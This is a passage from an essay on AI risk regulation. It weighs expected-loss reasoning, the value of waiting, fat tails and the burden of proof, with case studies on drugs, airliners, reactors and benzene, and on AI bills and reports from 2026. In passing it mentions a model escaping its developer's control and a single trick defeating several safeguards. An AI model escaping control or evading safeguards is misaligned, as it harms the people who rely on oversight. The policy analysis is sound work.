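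Douglas's argument is the stronger one for policy. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because a probability helps a government more than a bare verdict does. But researchers should also report how they treated the borderline cases and what the probability would have been if they had treated them differently. Someone marking an AI model's half-right answers about growing viruses faces the same choice as the pathologists.

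Philosophers still disagree about how far this goes. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Brian MacGillivray wanted to keep risk assessment free of such judgments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), replying to him in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, grant that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument but hold that research involves trade-offs no formal method can settle.

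### When waiting pays

The expected-loss rule uses a single best estimate of *p*, so it gives the same result whether an estimate of 1% is well supported or a wild guess. The difference matters when better evidence is expected, because new evidence is more likely to change a guess.

Suppose the government thinks the yearly probability is either 0.1% or 1.9% and considers each equally likely. The average is 1%, twice the probability needed to justify the testing law. The table gives the law's yearly benefit in billions of dollars.

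| | If *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 1.9% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 0.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Harm prevented, less the $1 billion cost | −0.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| The same, if the law applies only when *p* is high | 0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Acting now is worth $1 billion a year on average. A government that knew the true probability would pass the law only when it was high, and would gain $1.4 billion a year on average. Knowing the probability is therefore worth an extra $0.4 billion a year.

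Now suppose a study will reveal the true probability in exactly one year. If the government can never repeal the law, acting now yields $1 billion in each year of its planning period. Waiting yields nothing in the first year and an average of $1.4 billion in each later year. Acting now yields more over three years ($3 billion versus $2.8 billion), but waiting yields more over four ($4.2 billion versus $4 billion). The totals are equal at 3.5 years, so waiting is better only if the law would matter for longer than that.

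If the government can repeal the law at no cost, it should act now and revise the law when the study arrives. It then gains $1 billion in the first year as well as the $1.4 billion a year afterwards, so acting now is better than waiting over any time horizon. Most real laws fall between these extremes, because companies spend money on compliance that they can't get back. If repeal would waste a fixed sum, acting first has an even chance of wasting it, so it is still better than waiting as long as the sum is below $2 billion. People who worry about lock-in, as opponents of early AI rules often do, can then argue about whether the loss would exceed that figure.

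These sums assume that the study is always right, which favours waiting. If it were right only four times in five, a reassuring result would lower the estimate of *p* only to 0.46%, just under the 0.5% threshold, and dropping the law would save very little. The study would be worth $0.04 billion a year instead of $0.4 billion, and waiting a year for it would pay only over horizons longer than 26 years. People who propose waiting for a study should therefore say how reliable they expect it to be.

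### When the knowledge goes stale

The calculation also assumes that the study's finding stays true, which is unlikely in AI because models can improve several times over during a single study. Suppose the finding holds for two years, after which the government again considers 0.1% and 1.9% equally likely. The study then brings in an extra $0.4 billion a year for only two years, or $0.8 billion, while waiting for it still costs $1 billion. Waiting for a single study therefore loses $0.2 billion over any horizon of three years or more, even if the law is permanent. The finding would have to hold for more than two and a half years for the benefit of waiting to exceed the cost.

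If the study were repeated each time its findings expired, waiting would become slightly better for a government that could never repeal the law, by $0.2 billion over five years. A government that could repeal the law would still do best to act first and adjust the law after each study. So when findings go out of date quickly, promising to wait for one big study is a poor plan, and regular measurement is worth much more.

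*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, includes a similar trade-off. Safety research done later may be more productive, and its results have less time to lose value as AI advances, but postponing it leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

### Harms and rules that cannot be undone

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to do anything irreversible, even if the planner doesn't mind taking risks. A planner who leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year if it turns out to be worth little, but can't restore a cleared forest after learning that it was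 valuable.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result in a simple form. Let *B*(0) and *B*(1) be the future benefits of leaving the land alone and of developing it, both uncertain today. The value of keeping the choice open is

E[max{*B*(0), *B*(1)}] − max{E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]},

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first part is what the planner gets on average by learning the facts and then choosing, and the second is what the planner gets by choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference can never be negative, because a planner who learns the facts can always make the same choice anyway. In the example of the testing law, it is $1.4 billion minus $1 billion, or $0.4 billion a year.

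Both sides of the AI debate can use this result, because people who want early rules say the irreversible step is releasing a dangerous model, and people who want to wait say it is passing the law. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives an example that weighs both kinds of irreversibility. A policy with an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion would end a source of pollution, and in ten years people will know whether the pollution does more or less harm than they now expect. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours acting now by $0.5 billion. But acting now gives up the chance to save the $2 billion, and once Pindyck counts that, waiting is better by $0.087 billion. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $0.162 billion. Since a modest change in one assumption reverses the advice, an appeal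 to irreversibility settles little without figures for both sides.

Pindyck also found that the reason to wait comes entirely from the possibility of good news. Likewise, the $0.4 billion a year in the AI example is half of the $0.8 billion that the law would waste if the danger proved small. Making the worst case worse while keeping the average the same strengthens the case for waiting rather than for acting immediately, because the average can stay the same only if the good case gets better.

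The speed of learning matters as well as the cost. In a stylised climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while acting early is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. It is harder to tell which case applies to AI, because people are learning quickly but the technology is also changing quickly.

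Some knowledge comes only from using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw, from learning by waiting, which delays the benefits. They model a regulator overseeing a company that gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is harmful. The regulator doesn't know what the company has privately learned. They prove that a limit on how far the technology may grow in each period, adjusted as news arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. Such a limit lets some learning by doing continue and keeps the option of stopping later. To set the right limit, though, the regulator needs to know how likely the technology is to be harmful, and many people in the AI debate doubt that anyone knows this.

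Such calculations may also matter less in practice than getting the basic figures right. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about their future value justified more conservation, but made much less difference than questions such as what the forests were worth to people in other countries. For AI, a better estimate of *e* might similarly improve a decision more than a refined theory of when to act.

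### When nobody can defend a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there is no usable *p* for the most extreme AI risks. They write in *AI Snake Oil*, in a passage Casper and colleagues quote, "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a sound forecast needs either a record of similar events, such as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, such as astronomers have for asteroids. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither, so their numbers are personal hunches, even though they look like measurements.

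The spread of estimates supports them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. A worked example that Gan uses includes a 75% chance of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but that figure is for an irreversible loss of human control during an unrestrained race to build very advanced AI.

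One reply is that a government cannot avoid taking a position on *p*. If it rejects the $1 billion testing law and accepts the other figures, it is acting as if the yearly probability were below 0.5%. Judging whether *p* is above a threshold is also easier than estimating *p* itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this helps only when the credible estimates all fall on the same side of the threshold.

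Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament estimates of extinction risk are about 0.04% a year for the specialists and 0.005% for the superforecasters. Suppose extinction counted as a loss of only $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and the testing law would prevent a fifth of this risk too. The law would need a probability of 0.005% to break even, so it would be roughly break-even on the superforecasters' estimate and clearly worthwhile on the specialists'. The $100 billion ban would need 0.125%, which is higher than either estimate. These results depend on the size of the loss, *L*. At $1,000 trillion, the ban would be worthwhile on the specialists' estimate but not on the superforecasters'. People with very different views of the danger could therefore agree on the testing law while disagreeing about the ban.

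Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Better computer security, for example, also stops ordinary criminals. Governments should adopt such measures first. But the second condition is too strict as a general requirement, because it leaves out the benefit of reducing the risk. Fire insurance would fail it too. Their best answer is that governments cannot insure against everything people imagine, and don't spend much time worrying about alien invasions. That is a good reason to ask for specific evidence of danger, such as test results, before adopting measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is real, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero once such evidence exists.

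They also argue that strict controls on AI development would probably increase the danger. That may be true, but it is also a forecast about unprecedented events, so their doubts about such forecasts should apply to it.

Another way to decide without probabilities is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which statisticians call *minimax*. Jeffrey called it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because whoever uses it behaves as though nature were an opponent trying to harm them. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise but said nobody had explained when.

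Gan uses a milder form of worst-case planning. His regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, and only makes promises that hold at every level of productivity it cannot rule out. In his numerical scenario, the regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe to about 1% a month and delay AI development by no more than a year. It can promise both only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as his central estimate. A company can meet both limits by putting all its computing power into safety research first and then developing AI at the usual pace, but this policy requires a somewhat higher minimum productivity. At that minimum, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development in his central scenario, and gives up 13% of the value of five years' services to customers. The regulator no longer needs a probability for each level of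 productivity, but somebody still has to defend the minimum and the rest of the scenario, which is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments instead of measurements.

### The precautionary principle

In Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed on a version of the *precautionary principle* from environmental law, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) quote a similar version, which calls for measures "at an acceptable cost". They describe the principle as "devoid of practical content", though they think its message to politicians is clear. Neither version specifies how likely the damage must be or what cost is acceptable, so a government that follows the principle still needs something like the expected-loss rule.

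Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require precaution whenever an activity might cause serious harm. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that they forbid everything, including the precautions. Keeping a new medicine off the market protects patients from its side effects but lets others die of the disease. Closing nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Blocking a powerful AI model may prevent an attack, but it may also delay a treatment or let a less careful developer take the lead.

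Defenders can reply that the risks on the two sides are rarely equal. A delayed product can usually come out later, while extinction is permanent. Sunstein accepts much of this. He does not object to the weak versions, and he supports special precautions against catastrophes when nobody can assign probabilities, provided the precautions are not too costly and don't create comparable dangers. Those conditions partly answer Jeffrey's question about when extreme caution makes sense. They support cheap and reversible measures against AI catastrophes more clearly than they support a long ban, which could be very costly and might create serious risks of its own.

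### Extreme losses

The expected-loss rule requires a single figure for *L*, but a catastrophe could vary in size. Suppose a loss of $1 trillion has a yearly probability of 1%, a loss of $10 trillion 0.1%, a loss of $100 trillion 0.01%, and so on. Each size adds $10 billion to the expected yearly loss, so the total grows with every size added. If the probability instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the sizes would add $10 billion, $1 billion, $0.1 billion and so on, and the total would never exceed about $11.1 billion. A distribution has a *fat tail* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as their size increases, as in the first case.

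The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change might have a tail of this kind. Scientists have too little experience of extreme warming to rule out terrible outcomes, and each further loss hurts people more as they become poorer. Under his assumptions, the expected harm had no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem". An ordinary cost-benefit study that used only the most likely outcomes would then leave out the unlikely ones that account for most of the expected harm.

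William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The probabilities of more extreme outcomes must fall slowly enough, and the harm must increase without limit as people approach complete ruin. The second condition implies that people would pay almost anything to remove the tiniest chance of ruin, but they don't. If the harm has a limit, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works again.

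Weitzman's best answer was that the result then depends on where the analyst puts the limit, and nobody knows where it belongs. In the fat-tailed example, stopping at $1 trillion gives an expected loss of $10 billion a year, while stopping at $1,000 trillion gives $40 billion. Nordhaus was right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, but a single confident figure can hide the most important assumption, as Weitzman rightly argued. An official who estimates the losses from AI should therefore publish the result for several limits and say which measures pass at every limit.

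### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If *L* can be as large as anyone likes, the rule seems to justify almost any measure. With a loss of a billion trillion dollars, the testing law would be worth having at a probability of five in a trillion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made fun of this reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a fantastic reward. Jeffrey had noticed the same pattern in Pascal's original wager about God and in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends the search for knowledge even if it may be hopeless. Jeffrey calculated that if knowledge is worth about 1,000 times the effort of searching for it, the search is rational at a probability of success of only 0.001.

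The best defence of the rule is that it also includes *e*. When a danger is extremely remote, people usually have no idea whether a measure would make it more or less likely, so their best estimate of *e* is about zero, and the vast loss is multiplied by a number close to zero. The mugger's victim has no reason to think paying is more likely to bring the reward than refusing. This defence fails if someone has even a slight reason to think the measure would help.

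Another response is to ignore probabilities below some limit. Regulators already do something similar. Douglas mentions that US agencies accept a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million from certain chemicals. But the answer then depends on how people divide up the risks. A thousand dangers of one in a million each would fall under the limit, although together they come to about one in 1,000.

The worry applies to some arguments about AI more than others. The more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament gave a yearly probability of 0.005%, or about one in 20,000, which is far higher than anything the mugger relies on. People who think even that figure is much too high disagree about the evidence, and a theory of tiny probabilities won't settle that disagreement. A government can also check whether a proposal depends on enormous numbers by repeating the calculation with the largest loss it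 would use when planning for a pandemic or a war. If the measure still passes, it can be defended without putting a price on human extinction.

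## Choosing who must prove what

When some credible estimates of a danger are above the threshold that would justify a measure and others are below it, the side with the burden of proof loses. Governments have assigned that burden differently for medicines, airliners, nuclear reactors and workplace chemicals, and proposals for AI differ almost as much.

### Drugs

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new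 drug.

The 1938 law put the burden of proof on companies but let them start selling a drug if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the clock each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, eventually in more than 10,000 children worldwide. The evidence in Kelsey's file had been inconclusive, and a less stubborn reviewer would have let the drug through.

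In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval of new drugs and made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which the FDA usually took to mean two trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial, it has about a one in 1,600 chance of looking beneficial in two. Since 1997 the FDA has been able to accept one trial with other supporting evidence.

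The FDA also reviewed drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, when nobody had to prove that they worked. By 1984 it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing the ineffective ones for years, and this ordinary use had not revealed that they didn't work.

In 1992, because patients with AIDS were dying while they waited for drugs to be proven, the FDA introduced *accelerated approval* for serious illnesses. A company can sell a drug based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, but it must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, went on sale this way in 2011. The confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, found that it did not work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because the manufacturer contested its withdrawal.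 Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug.

The standard for emergency use is lower still. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 under this standard in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation 11 weeks later, after a large trial found no benefit. Both this decision and the one on Makena were mistakes, but the FDA took years to reverse the Makena decision. A weak evidence standard does much less damage when the regulator can quickly reverse its decision.

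### Aircraft

Aircraft makers also have the burden of proof, but they must meet a numerical standard. Under US and European guidance, any failure likely to destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. No single fault may cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is.

European guidance explains where the figure comes from. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one accident per 10 million hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally, which gave each failure a limit of one per billion hours. Nobody could do the same calculation for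 an AI model today, because that would require a long accident record and a reasonably complete list of the ways a model can fail.

Nobody can fly a new aircraft for billions of hours before selling it, so makers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how pilots behave. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it within seconds, so it classed the failure in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". The limit for major failures is looser, at about one in 100,000 flight hours.

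In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the nose-down movement but had not simulated the sensor fault, which also set off several alarms at once.

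Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a common arrangement because the FAA lacks the staff to do it all. A US House committee later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. In 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The one-in-a-billion standard remained in force throughout, but nobody applied it to the MCAS failure because of Boeing's assumption about pilots.

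Boeing had to show that the 737 MAX was safe before certification, but once it was in service, officials also seem to have expected proof that it was dangerous before they would ground it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. If each of the roughly 4,800 aircraft expected in the fleet flew 60,000 hours, the one-in-a-billion standard would allow about 0.3 crashes from this failure, so the estimate was about 50 times the limit. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. Two days after the second crash, when many countries had already grounded the aircraft, the head of the FAA said that its review gave no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded it the next day.

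An AI developer's argument that its model is safe may depend on a similar assumption, such as that the model will refuse dangerous requests or that staff will notice when it misbehaves. Requiring the developer to prove safety achieves little unless someone outside the company checks these assumptions.

### Nuclear reactors

A company that wants to run an American reactor must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that there is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public. In 1986 the NRC also published numerical goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in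 an accident, so the first goal is about 5 in 10 million a year. For everyday work the NRC uses a simpler target, that serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

These calculations have a mixed history. In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The method had been better at finding weak points than at estimating the total risk. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator errors as major sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident.

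By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,500 years. At the American goal of one damaged core per 10,000 years of operation, there should have been one or two, but there had been five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Chernobyl reactor wasn't designed to meet American goals. The three at Fukushima are more instructive, because a single tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of all of them. Multiplying the probabilities of separate failures gives the correct combined probability only if the failures are independent. If an AI model has three safeguards and each fails once in 100 attacks, a developer might claim a combined failure rate of one in a million, but if the same trick defeats all three, the true rate is one in 100.

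The NRC therefore treats the numbers as goals and does not license a reactor on a calculation alone. Operators must also provide several separate barriers and show that the plant can survive specified accidents.

### Benzene

In the United States, the regulator has the burden of proof when it limits workplace chemicals. From 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited benzene, an industrial solvent, to an average of 10 parts per million in the air workers breathed. By 1977 studies had linked benzene to leukaemia, and in 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 part per million. It had not estimated how many deaths exposure at the old limit caused. Its policy was that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so exposure should be as low as industry could manage.

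Oil and chemical companies sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit left workers facing a "significant risk". He gave two examples rather than a fixed number. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol fumes significant. He added that OSHA didn't need anything close to scientific certainty and could use cautious assumptions.

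OSHA did not restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987. By then it estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers, almost 100 times the risk in Stevens's second example. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, two specialists in occupational health, estimated in 1989 that the delay since 1978 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths.

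The Court caused only part of this delay, since OSHA took until December 1985 to propose a replacement. The ruling did some good by making OSHA estimate how large a risk was before regulating it, which any government using the expected-loss rule would need to do. But OSHA's original judgment was right even though the evidence for it was inconclusive, and the delay harmed workers.

Benzene stayed the same while OSHA gathered its evidence, but a developer might replace an AI model before a regulator could build a case against it, even if that took only a year. The regulator would then have to start again.

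### Where AI proposals fall on the scale

A US bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic is closest to the benzene rule. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic circulated it in Congress. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

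The $1 billion and 50-person figures match those in California's law, which uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for. They are harder to use for deciding when a government may block a model, because the danger must also be "imminent". Suppose a model gave terrorists a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe within five years. The expected loss would be $100 billion, but a court might well find that the danger was not imminent. A model likely to cause $1.1 billion of damage next month would meet the test much more easily, although the expected loss would be about a hundredth as large.

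The draft would also do little in cases like the inconclusive biological-weapons tests of 2025. If one of the companies had refused to add safeguards, the government would have had little evidence to show a judge.

Much of the government's evidence would come from independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and test companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

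An evaluation can be reliable even if the company pays for it, since drug companies pay for their own trials too. But the FDA decides what a trial must show and checks the data. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, and argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

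A reasonable argument for going to court is that a government that could block any model on suspicion might use the power to punish a company it disliked or to protect a rival, and a judge would make that harder. An emergency order could require less evidence and still address this concern if it expired after, say, 30 days unless a court extended it.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later wrote that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, but that would not change the evidence standard.

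British MPs have moved in the opposite direction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. One is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". The list also includes the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and powers to restrict or halt a model.

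Britain already has a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily. The committee points out that this does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, and at present the company has the final say. The committee's proposal to require evidence before release would change that only if someone had the power to reject the evidence and stop the model.

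The British government has been less keen on compulsory assessments. In April 2026 a minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop dangerous systems, replied that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated where people use them. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described plans to develop better safety practices with companies but said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

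Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft argues that these models may have new abilities and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. But requiring a test does not settle who has the burden of proof. If a developer could release a model after an unclear result, the burden would be on the government, even though the test was compulsory.

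| Regime | Who must prove the case | Evidence standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, ordinary approval | Company | Controlled trials, usually two | The drug stays off the market |
| US drugs, accelerated approval | Company | An early sign reasonably likely to predict a benefit | The drug is on sale until a further trial reports |
| Airliners | Company | About one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | No certificate |
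| US nuclear reactors | Operator | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | No licence |
| US workplace chemicals | Regulator | Significant risk | The old limit stays |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government, in court | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The company can release the model |
| British law now | Nobody | None | The company decides |

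### Reasons to give developers the burden

*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, proposes requiring developers of high-risk systems to present evidence that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. It draws on other dangerous industries, including nuclear power.

The developer usually knows most about a model and can most easily find out more, because it has the training records, the unreleased versions and the engineers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the British parliament, makes a similar argument about responsibility for harm. The committee found that large developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks.

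The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there is. If the government has to prove danger, a developer gains nothing from a rigorous test, because a clear result can only hurt it. A developer that has to prove safety has a reason to pay for better tests, because an unclear result costs it money. The FDA's review of older drugs suggests that much can go unnoticed without that incentive.

Suppose developers produce 100 models, of which five are dangerous, and tests give a clear and correct answer for 60% of both the safe and the dangerous ones. The tests are inconclusive for the other 38 safe models and two dangerous ones. A rule that makes developers prove safety holds back all 40, while one that makes the government prove danger lets all 40 go on sale. Putting the burden on developers therefore holds back 19 safe models for each dangerous one it stops, which is worthwhile only if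 releasing a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If a few months' delay cost $100 million per model, the dangerous model would have to do more than $1.9 billion in damage. A biological attack could easily do that much, but a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice would not.

The arithmetic supports putting the burden of proof on developers for a few catastrophic risks and on the government for most others. This result depends heavily on the share of models that are dangerous. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be 999 false alarms for each dangerous model caught.

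### Objections to giving developers the burden

Drug companies also know a great deal about their products, but making them prove effectiveness harmed some patients. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing or late medicines than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics answered that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries saw one too. His figures probably exaggerate the law's effect, but the harm he described is real and hard to see. Officials who approve a harmful drug may have to explain it to Congress, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know it could have helped them, so officials are tempted to delay. An AI regulator would face the same temptation.

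A burden of proof on developers is also harder to apply across borders. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. If a company published a model's weights from abroad, people in Britain could download them even if the company had not provided the evidence Parliament required. The company could also keep its best models out of Britain. A country with a large market, such as the United States, could enforce the requirement more easily, but not against every foreign developer.

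The most difficult objection is that nobody can prove a general-purpose system safe for everything people might do with it. A drug company tests a pill for a particular illness, and an aircraft maker knows roughly how airlines will fly the plane. A chatbot may draft a contract, advise a patient and write software on the same day. If a developer checked 1,000 uses and was 99.9% sure that each was safe, it would be only about 37% sure that all of them were safe, assuming the risks were independent. Users would also soon find uses that the developer had not checked, so a law that required proof of safety for every use would amount to a ban.

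The British minister's answer is to regulate AI at the point of use. This works well for many harms. A hospital, for example, can test an AI system on its own patients' records and knows what harm a mistake could do. The approach works badly when users intend harm, because a terrorist, for example, won't carry out a safety assessment. It also does nothing about a model that causes harm inside the developer's company before anyone else has used it.

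A better answer is to ask developers to prove less. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends that developers of the most capable models prepare a *safety case* before release, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a specific setting. For example, a developer might argue that a model sold only through its own website, with stated safeguards, does not raise the chance of a biological attack above a set level. That claim is still hard to prove, but it is much narrower than "this model is safe". If the developer later wanted to publish the model's weights, it would need a new argument, because users could remove the safeguards.

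Drug regulation involves the same compromise. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but American doctors can prescribe it for others. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses. The company has to provide evidence only for the uses it advertises, and doctors take responsibility for the rest. This is reassuring only because doctors have training and can lose their licences, unlike most people who use AI models.

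### Deciding how safe is safe enough

A developer cannot prove that a risk is acceptable until someone has defined "acceptable". If the law doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, developers will choose one themselves. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. This fits Richard Jeffrey's view that scientists should leave such decisions to others.

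Ministers could start from the nuclear goal of a yearly risk of death of 5 in 10 million for each person. This goal would allow a yearly probability of about 0.2% for an AI catastrophe that killed 75,000 of the 340 million people in the United States, but only 0.00005% for one that killed everyone. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction about 100 times higher than that limit.

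Such a limit can conflict with a cost-benefit calculation. The $1 billion testing law was worth having only if the yearly probability of a 75,000-death catastrophe was above 0.5%. At 0.3%, the risk would exceed the nuclear goal, but the law would cost more than it saved. Ministers would then have to find a cheaper measure or admit that they accept more risk from AI than from reactors. The nuclear goal may also be too lenient for AI, because it concerns the risk to one person living near a plant and gives no extra weight to a disaster that kills many people at once.

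### Choices between release and a ban

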